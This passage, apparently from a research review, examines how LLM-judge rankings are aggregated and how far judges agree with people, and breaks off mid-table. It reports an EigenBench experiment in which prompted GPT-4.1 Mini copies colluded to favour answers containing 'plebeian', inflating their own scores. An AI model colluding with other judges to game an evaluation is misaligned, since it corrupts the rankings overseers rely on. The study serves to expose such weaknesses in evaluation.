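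The Plackett-Luce model extends this idea to whole lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks a favourite from all the answers, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. The probability of the order B, A, C is

P(B, A, C) = π_B / (π_A + π_B + π_C) × π_A / (π_A + π_C)

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the relative chances of picking each of two answers don't depend on which others are available (Luce's choice axiom). When Tripathi and colleagues replaced one answer in a list, they found that real judges can break this rule. For the invented rankings, Plackett-Luce also puts B first, with strengths of about 0.53 for B, 0.32 for A and 0.15 for C.

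The Mallows model starts from a central order C and makes a ranking less likely the further it is from C:

P(r) = φ^d(r, C) / Z, with φ between 0 and 1

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nearly all rankings match the central order when φ is close to 0, and they are nearly random when φ is close to 1. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) shows that the likelihood depends on C only through C's total distance from the rankings. The most likely central order is therefore the one with the smallest total distance, which is the Kemeny-Young order, so Mallows puts A first in the example, as Kemeny-Young does.

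### How much the six methods add

The table gives the scores that Sana and colleagues report for the 8B models.

| Model | Average Borda score | Win rate | Wins minus losses | Bradley-Terry | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 2.459 | 0.615 | 13,762 | 0.384 | 0.375 |
| US-Rep | 2.118 | 0.530 | 3,542 | 0.102 | 0.113 |
| Soft Panel | 2.006 | 0.501 | 167 | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| Full | 1.930 | 0.482 | −2,113 | −0.070 | 0.026 |
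| Base | 1.488 | 0.372 | −15,358 | −0.432 | −0.584 |

The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce columns show the logarithms of the strengths, so only the differences between models matter.

In a complete list of five, a model's Borda score is how many of its four opponents it beats. Dividing its average score by four therefore gives the share of its pairwise comparisons that it won. For Hard Panel, 2.459 / 4 = 0.615, which matches the reported win rate.

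The column of wins minus losses is what the paper calls the Copeland score. It adds up every pairwise win and loss across the rankings, rather than first deciding each pair by majority. A model that beats an average of B opponents loses to 4 − B, so over 15,000 rankings the score is

15,000 × (B − (4 − B)) = 15,000 × (2B − 4)

For Hard Panel this gives 13,770, which differs from the reported 13,762 only because of rounding. This version of Copeland always ranks models in the same order as Borda. In the invented example it would give B a score of +4, A +2 and C −6, placing B first even though a majority of the lists rank A above B.

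The Bradley-Terry order also has to match the order of win totals when all the models take part in the same number of comparisons. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that the fitted strengths make each competitor's expected number of wins equal its actual number. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) adds that a stronger competitor always has a higher expected total against the same opponents. However, Sana and colleagues used slightly different data for this fit. They used 30,000 pairwise verdicts, one per pair of models per question, and each was presumably the majority verdict of the five rankings.

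This leaves win totals, Kemeny-Young and Plackett-Luce as three partly separate checks. The Kemeny-Young result rules out the conflict in the invented example. Each model must have beaten the next in at least half of the rankings, because otherwise swapping the two would have reduced the total distance. The order doesn't depend on the choice between Borda and majority voting. But all six methods use GPT-5.2's verdicts, so none can correct a bias in those verdicts.

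The Mallows fit also measures how much the individual rankings varied. Sana and colleagues report a dispersion value of 0.219, which matches their win rates if each additional reversed pair makes a ranking about 0.80 times as likely (e^−0.219, which corresponds to φ in the formula above). Under that fit, a ranking reverses about four of the ten pairs in the overall order on average, compared with five for a random ranking. Hard Panel's first place is a stable average over thousands of questions, but it is little help in predicting which model will give the best answer to the next one.

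### Five rankings of one question

When GPT-5.2 ranked the answers to the same question twice, the two rankings differed on only about one pair of answers in ten. Most of the variation was therefore between questions, and having GPT-5.2 rank the same answers again added little information.

A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish estimates how many independent observations a set of k related ones is worth:

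n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two observations. If ρ is 0, the k observations are equivalent to k independent ones, and if ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only one. For two evenly matched models, the correlation between two verdicts is twice their agreement rate minus one. Kendall's tau is related to agreement in the same way, so the reported average tau of 0.776 can serve as a rough value for ρ. Five observations are then equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.776), or about 1.2, independent ones. By this estimate, the 15,000 rankings contain about as much information as 3,700 independent ones.

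Sana and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data, allowing repeats, to see how much the result varies. For the Borda, Copeland and Plackett-Luce scores, they drew individual rankings. This treats the five rankings of a question as unrelated, which affects the intervals. It would be better to draw whole questions and keep all five rankings of each together.

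They did draw whole questions for the head-to-head win rates, so we can estimate the difference. Soft Panel's 52.0% win rate against Full has an interval of ±1.4 points, which would have been only ±0.8 points if all 15,000 rankings had been independent. For Hard Panel against Full, the interval was about twice as wide as it would have been with independent rankings. The Soft Panel figures also suggest that two rankings of the same question agreed on the order of Soft Panel and Full only about three quarters of the time, well below the 89% average for all pairs.

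Resampling whole questions would probably make the Borda intervals 1.7 to 2.1 times as wide, and at most about √5 (2.2) times. Soft Panel's interval, reported as 1.986 to 2.025, would widen to about 1.97 to 2.04 and roughly meet Full's interval. Soft Panel would still lead Full, because the interval for its direct win rate against Full already accounts for repeated questions and stays above 50%.

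The replication with smaller models is less certain. For the models with one billion parameters, the Borda gap between Soft Panel and Full was 0.038, half the gap at eight billion. The Kemeny-Young order was the same in only 94% of samples, and those samples treated every ranking as independent. Sampling whole questions instead of individual rankings would probably produce more reversals.

Even whole questions may not be fully independent, because GPT-5.2 wrote 40 for each clause. A model that does well on one question about jealousy may also do well on the other 39. Drawing whole clauses would test whether the result depends on a few of the 75 clauses.

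### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of different judges may not solve the problem of repetition. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its answer differed from the most common human label.

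The judges tended to make mistakes on the same items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by Kish's formula the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent ones. At that level of correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. A majority vote of the panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

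Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Kohli also tried giving more accurate judges more weight, and estimating each judge's typical mistakes with an algorithm. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when given the correct labels. On a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, the nine judges were again equivalent to about two independent judges.

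### Estimating each judge's reliability

Some judges may still deserve more weight than others. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability parameter γ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The score s is the logarithm of a model's strength. When two models' scores differ by one point, a judge with a reliability γ of 2 prefers the stronger model 88% of the time, while a judge with a γ of 0.1 does so 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. The method estimates the scores and reliabilities together from the verdicts, without human labels. A judge whose verdicts agree with the estimated order gets a high γ and has more influence on the scores.

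In simulations with judges of unequal reliability, ordinary Bradley-Terry scores converged to the wrong values, and more data only narrowed the confidence intervals around them. The judge-aware intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time, as they should.

The best evidence of agreement with human judgement comes from 20 models on Chatbot Arena. The ranking from ten LLM judges had a correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes with the judges weighted, and 0.9699 without weighting. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first. But GPT-4's score of 0.728 was barely above Claude-v1's 0.725, and each had a margin of error of about 0.21, so the data don't establish which was better. Both correlations are high partly because the models varied widely in ability, from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. On MT-Bench, the weighted and unweighted methods both reproduced the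 published order of five models, so that result gives no reason to prefer either.

Another test mixed six weak judges with two strong ones. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference order from 0.83 to 0.92, but the weighted method had itself produced that reference from the full data. The test therefore shows that the method can come close to its full-data order when most judges are weak, but it doesn't show whether that order is correct.

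Xu and colleagues say that γ does not measure objective correctness, and they leave shared biases to future work. The formula cannot separate a bias that all judges share from true quality. Suppose answer A has a true quality of 1 and answer B has 0.6, but every judge adds 0.8 to B for its formal tone. The judges then rank the answers as if A scored 1 and B scored 1.4. Their verdicts would be the same if B really were better by 0.4, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. A judge without the bias would prefer A, disagree with the estimated order and receive a low γ.

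*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps disagreements between judges visible. It models each judge's reliability and, separately, the judge's preferences that the consensus doesn't explain. In the paper's example, a coding expert prefers a short, correct program to a polished one with a fatal bug, while two general judges prefer the polished one. Pooling the three judges gives the correct program a 31% chance of winning, and adding more comparisons only makes that result look more certain. The method still ranks the polished program first in its consensus, but it also shows that the expert disagrees.

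This helps only if some judge disagrees. The method defines the consensus as the average of the judges' scores, so their separate preferences have to cancel out, and a bias common to every judge goes entirely into the consensus. A bias from just one source can also overwhelm the consensus. When Yu and colleagues added a source that always favoured certain models and supplied about as many verdicts as the whole panel, the correlation between the new ranking and the original fell to 0.17 on Chatbot Arena and 0.23 on MT-Bench, though the simpler methods did worse on both.

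### Models that judge one another

Sana also worked on *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), a method designed to measure models' values. A group of models answer everyday questions and then judge one another's answers against a constitution. Each judge first assesses two answers separately in writing, then compares them in both orders. If the verdict reverses when the order changes, it counts as a tie.

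A version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties turns these verdicts into a trust matrix T. Each entry T_ij estimates how often judge i would choose model j's answer as the best of the whole group. A model's final score is the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the judges who give it:

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij

Suppose model 1 picks its own answer 60% of the time and model 2's 40%, while model 2 picks model 1's answer 30% of the time and its own 70%. A simple average gives the models 0.45 and 0.55. The weighted scores are 0.43 and 0.57, because model 2 has the higher score and so its choices get more weight. The method assumes that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also a better judge of it. Chang and colleagues find this plausible for kindness but less so for plain speaking. The weighting also gives more influence to a model that wrongly prefers its own style.

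The researchers compared eight LLM judges with seven people, some of them on the research team, using a constitution about universal kindness. Each person judged about 50 scenarios. The researchers calculated the share of trust each judge gave to each of the eight models, then measured the distance between two judges by adding up the absolute differences in those shares. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, so the models seemed to match people about as well as people matched one another.

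The average distance between people includes each person's distance of zero from themselves. Without those zeros, the average is about 0.37, which makes the models look closer to people than people are to one another. Small samples probably explain part of that difference. Each person's scores are noisy because they are based on few scenarios, and this noise affects both sets of scores when comparing two people, but mostly one set when comparing a person with a model. The test is still one of the few direct checks of such a method on a question of values, although it covers only one value and seven people.

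A second check used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the key. The resulting order had a Kendall's tau of 0.77 with the models' true accuracy, so it reversed 12 of the 105 pairs. Consensus can therefore recover real differences in knowledge. This may not hold for judgments of kindness, which have no single right answer for capable models to converge on, because models may agree about kindness simply from having learned the same idea of it.

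Chang and colleagues also deliberately created a shared bias. They told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to include the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer containing it, then added up to five copies to a group of three ordinary versions of the model. The copies' scores rose rapidly as more were added, even though they didn't always follow the instructions. The researchers expect that a more forceful prompt would let the copies dominate the ranking once they formed a majority. A preference that several judges had picked up in training would raise scores in the same way, and researchers could not detect it from the verdicts alone.

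## Do judges and people agree when the question is about values?

Some LLM judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with one another when the task is to spot a named value or a breach of a written rule. Agreement can fall to chance, even between two people, when they must decide which of several similar answers would suit a particular person best. Ranking answers to a normative prompt often resembles this harder task, which researchers have tested much less.

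### Four answers for one described person

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, trained a small model to tailor its advice to people described in short profiles. One profile is of an 82-year-old African elder who leads traditional ceremonies, prefers affordable options and likes to support the local economy. He asks which musical instrument he should learn.

Each question had four answers, from four versions of the model. Full-GT learned only from the training data's own preference labels. The other three used those labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI-generated labels for the rest. The researchers picked the 20% at random for one version (Random), where the model was least certain for another (Entropy), and with their own method for the third (WAPA).

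Thirteen people ranked the answers without knowing which version had written them. They considered correctness, practical usefulness and how well each answer used the profile, and they could not declare ties. They produced 128 rankings of 96 cases, but 76 of the cases had only one rater. Three LLM judges ranked the answers by the same criteria and saw each case twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time.

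| Who is compared | Cases | Pairs ordered the same way | Same first choice | Identical ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and a person | 96 | 53.7% | 24.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen and a person | 32 | 55.6% | 25.4% | 4.9% |
| GLM and a person | 32 | 55.2% | 26.2% | 7.2% |
| Two people | 20 | 48.4% | 33.0% | 6.4% |
| Two random rankings | – | 50.0% | 25.0% | 4.2% |

People agreed with one another on 48.4% of pairs, which is lower than the agreement expected from shuffling the answers at random. All three judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another, which would usually count as human-level performance. But human-human agreement is a useful standard only when it is well above chance, as it was on MT-Bench, where it reached 81% with ties excluded.

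The figures are also imprecise. DeepSeek's 53.7% has a 95% confidence interval of 49.6% to 57.8%, so DeepSeek may do no better than chance. The human figure comes from only 20 cases, and random rankings of that many cases could easily give anything from 40% to 60%. People may agree with one another slightly more than they agree with the judges, but the true rate of agreement among people on this material is very unlikely to be near 81%.

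People still showed some preference between the four versions. The average ranks were 2.30 for WAPA, 2.31 for Full-GT, 2.65 for Entropy and 2.75 for Random, a wider spread than random rankings would usually produce. These averages imply that people ranked WAPA's answer above Random's about 61% of the time. If two people shared only that preference, they would agree on 0.61² + 0.39², or 52%, of such pairs. A group can therefore prefer one model overall even if its members agree barely more often than chance on individual questions.

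DeepSeek did not reproduce this preference. The average ranks it gave the versions ranged only from 2.42 to 2.56, and its top-ranked version was Random, which people had ranked last. It also changed its first choice in 42 of 96 cases when the answers appeared in reverse order. Ding and colleagues did not repeat any rankings in the same order, so they can't tell how many of these changes came from the order and how many from ordinary variation. Three other prompts did not improve DeepSeek's agreement with people.

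Much of the disagreement probably arose because the answers were so similar. All four told the elder to learn the drum and mentioned ceremonies, storytelling and cost. They differed mainly in whether they addressed his wish to support the local economy. The raters also had to imagine what a stranger would want. Agreement on ranked lists is not always near chance. When OpenAI's participants ranked four answers by their own preferences, they agreed with its model's rankings about 80% of the time.

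DeepSeek did much better in a separate test, where it chose between two answers from the original dataset and matched the recorded synthetic preference 79.2% of the time. A judge can therefore agree well with synthetic preferences and still be close to chance at matching how people rank new answers, although the two tasks also differed in other ways. Ding and colleagues kept the human rankings as their main evidence.

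### Named values and written rules

Agreement is much higher when the judge has to identify something specific. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas that set two values against each other, such as security against independence in a proposal for mass surveillance. The values came from a list of ten by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, each with a one-sentence definition. GPT-4o scored how strongly a response expressed a value and whether it defended or criticised that value.

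Three data science undergraduates independently scored 150 of the responses. The table shows the average correlation between raters, where 1 means their scores rise and fall together perfectly.

| Who is compared | Strength of the value | Support for the value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and a student | 0.748 | 0.735 |
| Two students | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus | 0.804 | 0.774 |

GPT-4o's scores matched the students' scores nearly as closely as the students' scores matched one another. The researchers compared GPT-4o with each student separately, so averaging the human scores did not inflate its agreement. But some of the responses were probably easy to score, because half of the experiment's conditions told the model writing them which side to take. A response written in the role of a security official, for example, will usually defend security. The students and GPT-4o were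 also identifying which values a response expressed, and people who agree that a response favours security may still disagree about whether it should.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) provides some evidence that ranking works for this kind of task. Its evaluator estimates how strongly a text expresses a value by ranking it against other texts. In comparisons with four LLM judges that rated texts directly, its estimate was closer to the human score 60% to 79% of the time. Here too, the evaluator judged how strongly a text expressed a named value, not which answer was best.

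With written rules, the result is similar on average, but agreement varies widely between rules. In the first study for *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. A second study measured agreement on each of nine rules separately. Six people, working in pairs, labelled 180 new responses, 20 for each rule. The table gives kappa for six of the rules and for all nine together.

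| Behaviour that the rule forbids | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person | GPT-5.4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal information, such as a body or a family | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Claiming to have emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Prolonging the conversation unnecessarily | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Imitating casual human speech | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
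| Flattering the user | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Deferring to the user when the user is wrong | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| All nine rules | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The judges did best on invented personal information, such as a model's claim to have a sister, which is visible in the text and can't be true. To identify flattery, a judge must decide how much praise the user's message deserved. People largely agreed with each other about that, but all three judges often disagreed with them.

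The figure for each rule is rough because it is based on only 20 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 also had an advantage, because the researchers had revised the written rules until its verdicts matched their reading. On the rule against prolonging a conversation, GPT-5.4 objected to 79% of responses in the main evaluation and Claude Opus 4.6 to 49%. The two people who labelled each response nearly always agreed about this rule, so its wording was clear enough for them but not for GPT-5.4.

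These differences had little effect on the overall order of the models. Each judge scored the same responses from 26 models and from three extra settings of one of them, and the judges' rankings correlated at 0.96 or higher. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the models' violation rates ranged from 14% to 68%, so most of them were easy to separate. The choice of judge mattered more when models had similar rates. GPT-5.5's violation rate was lower than Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.9 percentage points when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and by 6.5 points when GPT-5.4 was.

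### Abstract traits

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared people and LLM judges on five traits that range from fairly observable to highly interpretive. To rate guardedness, for example, raters said how much they agreed that the AI had held back from engaging fully with the request. The 151 human raters gave 906 sets of ratings to 300 responses from 25 models. Three LLM judges rated the same responses, except that no judge rated responses from its own developer's models.

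The first two columns of figures use the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings that is 1 when ratings are identical. The human column shows the reliability of the average of several people's ratings, so it isn't directly comparable with the next column. The last column compares average scores for whole models.

| Trait | Reliability of the human average | Judges and people, single responses | Judges and people, whole models (correlation) |
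|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

On single responses, the ordinary correlation between judges and people ranged from 0.60 for guardedness to 0.14 for deference. Contreras calls this a "concreteness gradient". The judges also agreed with one another most about guardedness and least about deference. In a separate set of safety tests, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports relatively high agreement between judges on whether a model had refused a request about violence, but weak agreement on cultural sensitivity.

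Noise in the human ratings only partly explains why the judges agreed with people more on some qualities than on others. If the human average has a reliability of R, even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with it at only about √R. For guardedness that limit is √0.43, or 0.66, and the judges came close with 0.60. For deference it is √0.20, or 0.45, but the judges reached only 0.14, so they missed much of what people did agree on.

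None of these studies varied only how concrete a criterion was. Guardedness may have varied more than deference in these responses, which would also make it easier to rate. Contreras chose the 300 responses partly to cover a wide range of judges' scores, so agreement on a typical set would probably be lower. Even an observable trait can mean different things to people and judges. The judges' verbosity scores for whole models correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's scores.

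Even so, the same broad pattern appears in three sets of material. This is a reason to trust GPT-5.2's rankings more on the public constitution's factual clauses than on its vaguer ones.

### Matching the majority

A high agreement rate on a moral question can also depend on how researchers combine the human answers. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three leading models classified ethical cases and matched the human majority's label 88.3% to 88.9% of the time, while people agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. The rates are nearly the same, but the models were compared with a majority vote, which is easier to match than another individual's answer, as it was on MT-Bench.

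*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* measures the size of this advantage. Six people had scored 400 descriptions of software changes from 0 to 4 on how well they explained the reason for the change. Their scores differed by at least two points on half of the descriptions. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for those 200 descriptions.

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| The six people with one another | 0.40 |
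| GPT-4 with the median of all six people | 0.63 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.57 |

GPT-4 scored 0.63 for agreement and people scored 0.40, but only GPT-4 was compared with people's pooled judgments. When people were also compared with pooled judgments, GPT-4's lead fell to 0.06, which could be due to chance. When both were compared with individuals, GPT-4 kept a small lead of 0.07. Over all 400 descriptions, however, it agreed with people slightly less than they agreed with one another.

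Selecting cases on which human raters disagreed creates a second distortion, because human agreement on those cases has to be low. In another set of ratings, three people scored summaries of Java and Python code. Where all three gave different scores for how much of the content a summary covered, GPT-4-turbo appeared to lead people by 0.43. The researchers then put one of the people in the judge's place and selected the cases on which the other two disagreed. That person appeared to lead the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same cases was 0.26 and 0.30. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not do consistently better.

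These examples come from software, but pooling raters' scores could mislead even more on values. Suppose six people score an answer about assisted dying, and three give it 1 out of 5 and three give it 5. The median is 3, which nobody chose, and a judge that returns 3 matches it. A judge that gives middling scores to every controversial answer would do well by this measure even if it agreed with none of the raters.

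Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* asked models and people to record the moral grounds for their labels, and found differences that noise in the human answers did not explain. This matters for ranking because two answers may argue for the same conclusion on different grounds. A judge that agrees with people about which actions are wrong may still rank those answers differently than people would.

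*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) shows how a model's habit of choosing certain kinds of options can look like agreement with people. People and GPT-5 each chose from four options in a dilemma: the two original ones, a compromise and a reframed alternative. Their agreement on the exact option was modest, at 0.382 for dilemmas about giving advice and 0.339 for those about taking action, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement looked better when people chose the compromise or the reframed alternative, because GPT-5 also chose one of those two in 79.5% of the advice dilemmas and 66.0% of the action dilemmas.

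When people chose one of the original options in an action dilemma, GPT-5 still chose an added option 64.7% of the time. It therefore picked added options about two thirds of the time, whether people had chosen an original option or an added one. In the advice dilemmas, its choices followed people's to some extent. GPT-5 was making its own choices here rather than judging answers, but a judge with the same tendency would favour compromise answers.

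### What low human agreement can mean

When people agree with each other only slightly more than chance, a judge may already agree with them nearly as much as anyone could. But people may also disagree because they want different things, and then there is no single preference for a judge to represent. The agreement rate can be the same in both cases.

Suppose two groups of 100 people each compare answers A and B. In the first group, everyone slightly prefers A but is unsure, and each person picks it 60% of the time. In the second, 60 people always prefer A and 40 always prefer B.

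| | Everyone leans slightly towards A | 60 people want A, 40 want B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two people | 52% | about 52% |
| Agreement with a judge that always picks A | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement of a person with their own earlier choice | 52% | 100% |
| People the judge consistently gets wrong | none | 40 |

In both groups, the judge agrees with people more often than they agree with one another. In the first group, people are unsure but all lean towards the same answer, and the judge picks that answer. In the second, people have firm but different preferences, and the judge's choice goes against the same 40 people every time. Asking each person again would distinguish the two groups, but Ding and colleagues collected only one ranking per person for each case, so their data can't show which group their raters resemble.

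Human ratings can also vary for reasons unrelated to the answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. The gap in ratings between people who read overstated and understated descriptions narrowed after they used the model but did not close. The quality of their work depended on the model, not the description. Hiding the models' names, as Chatbot Arena and Ding and colleagues did, removes an obvious source of such expectations.

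Raters can have a low agreement score even when they share the same overall opinion. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities rated AI-written stories about their own cultures. Agreement was good among Hausa raters (0.81) but poor among Xichangana raters (0.33). The Xichangana raters broadly agreed that the stories were culturally inadequate, and differed only over small distinctions between low scores. A judge ranking those stories would have little human preference to match.

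### Whose preferences a judge matches

Some groups do disagree firmly. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked five American and five mainland Chinese raters to score 626 images of food, clothing and buildings on a five-point scale. A convenience store meal, for example, may suggest poor quality to Americans but a fresh, reliable meal to people in China.

Raters within each group agreed fairly well with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese raters. But the correlation between the two groups' average scores was −0.12, and the averages differed by 1.77 points on a typical image. Both groups recognised which culture an image came from, so they were disagreeing about its merits rather than misunderstanding it. Pooling all ten raters would produce low agreement, and someone might mistake the difference between the two groups'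 standards for noise.

Six models that can read images, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, then acted as judges. Their scores differed from the American raters' average by 1.37 points and from the Chinese raters' average by 1.03. This gap comes entirely from the Chinese images, where the differences were 1.83 and 0.94 points. On the American images, the judges were slightly closer to the American raters.

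The judges rarely gave a score of 1 or 2, even when the American raters did, so their scores ended up closer to those of whichever group was more generous. On the Chinese images, that was usually the Chinese raters. Lee and colleagues had deliberately included many images that would divide the groups, and a different selection could reverse the result, so it does not show that the judges' scores generally reflect Chinese values. The developer's country had only a small effect, about a tenth of a point.

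Telling a judge to adopt an American or Chinese perspective moved its scores toward that group's ratings, but not far enough. With the best combination of model and prompt, scores for Chinese images were still 1.26 points from the American average. The best combinations came within 0.59 points of the American raters on American images and 0.68 points of the Chinese raters on Chinese images. Showing the judge five sample ratings from a group did not fix this. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

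The results for the African stories support that advice. No judge performed consistently across all five communities. The judges' scores matched those of Hausa raters most closely, but for the AmaXhosa community, no judge's correlation with the human scores remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. AmaXhosa raters had agreed with one another moderately well, at 0.60 to 0.63, so human disagreement alone is unlikely to explain the judges' poor results there.

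There is also no way to tell which of the US adults who helped write the public constitution GPT-5.2 matched best without human rankings to compare with the model's.

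## Is there a consistent order behind the list?

A judge may disagree with people because it orders the answers differently or because it has no stable order. A ranked list doesn't show which is the case, so researchers test for an order by having the judge compare the same items in pairs. In these tests, leading judges rarely contradicted themselves when the answers clearly differed in quality, but they contradicted themselves far more often when the answers were similar. When five models chose between moral wrongs, most sets of choices fitted only a weak order or none, and the order usually changed when researchers swapped the positions of the two options.

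### A loop that a list conceals

Suppose three answers advise someone whose brother has asked for a loan. A judge considers warmth, frankness and practical detail, and prefers whichever answer is better on two of these three qualities.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | A | B | C |
| Frankness | B | C | A |
| Practical detail | C | A | B |

A beats B on warmth and practical detail, B beats C on warmth and frankness, and C beats A on frankness and practical detail. The judge applies its rule without error or randomness, yet no order fits all three verdicts. If asked for a list, it must still return one of the six possible orders. Three of them (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) contradict one verdict, and the other three contradict two.

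Asking the judge to rank the same answers again may expose a loop in its preferences. If it switches between the three best-fitting lists, any two different ones have a Kendall's tau of −0.33. But if it always breaks the loop in the same place, perhaps because one answer sounds more polished, its lists will match perfectly. GPT-5.2's average tau of 0.776 on the constitution questions therefore shows that its lists were fairly stable, but not that its pairwise verdicts would produce the same order. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's lists reversed about one in seven of its own pairwise choices.

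### How often verdicts form loops

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges compare answers to general instructions, three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts violated it on 21% to 23%, regardless of the gap. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, no loops remained among the 20 models. Newer judges are not always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

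Even when few triples form a loop (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), many prompts can contain one. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. On coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a loop, compared with 25% for random verdicts. Because eight summaries make 56 triples, a third to a half of the articles still had at least one loop. On fluency, one judge's verdicts contained a loop for two thirds of the articles.

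Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by finding the order that contradicted the fewest verdicts, but the more coherent order was not necessarily more accurate. Compared with counting wins, this method brought one judge's ranking of the eight summarisers closer to the human ranking, moved another's further away and made no difference for the other two. Each change was equivalent to reordering one pair out of 28.

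Many violations may be near-ties rather than true loops. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges compare school texts by how easy they were to understand, and student essays by quality. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. No judge produced a true loop. Almost all the violations were cases where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. This can be reasonable, because two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

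How each study handled ties probably explains part of the contrast. Gupta and Kumar collected three verdicts per pair, so every pair had a winner and near-ties could turn into loops. A strict ranked list also forces a winner in every pair.

### Two measures of inconsistency

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges without human labels. The judge compares every pair of answers to a question in both orders, and may declare a tie. The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. The second, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

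The table works out both measures for two invented judges. With three answers there are three pairs and six verdicts.

| Comparison | Looping judge chooses | Wavering judge chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, in either order | A | A |
| B and C, in either order | B | B |
| A and C, with A first | C | A |
| A and C, with C first | C | C |
| **Intra-pair instability** | 0/3 = 0 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| **Weak total order violation** | 2 | 1 |

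The looping judge always picks the same answer from a given pair, so it scores a perfect 0 on the first measure, but two of its verdicts must change to break the loop. The wavering judge picks whichever of A and C comes first, and changing one of its verdicts gives the order A, B, C.

Feng and colleagues used 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs and 30 verdicts per question. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table shows seven of the 13 judges and a group of people who judged 50 of the questions.

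| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy | Unstable pairs, hard | Verdicts to change out of 30, easy | Verdicts to change out of 30, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
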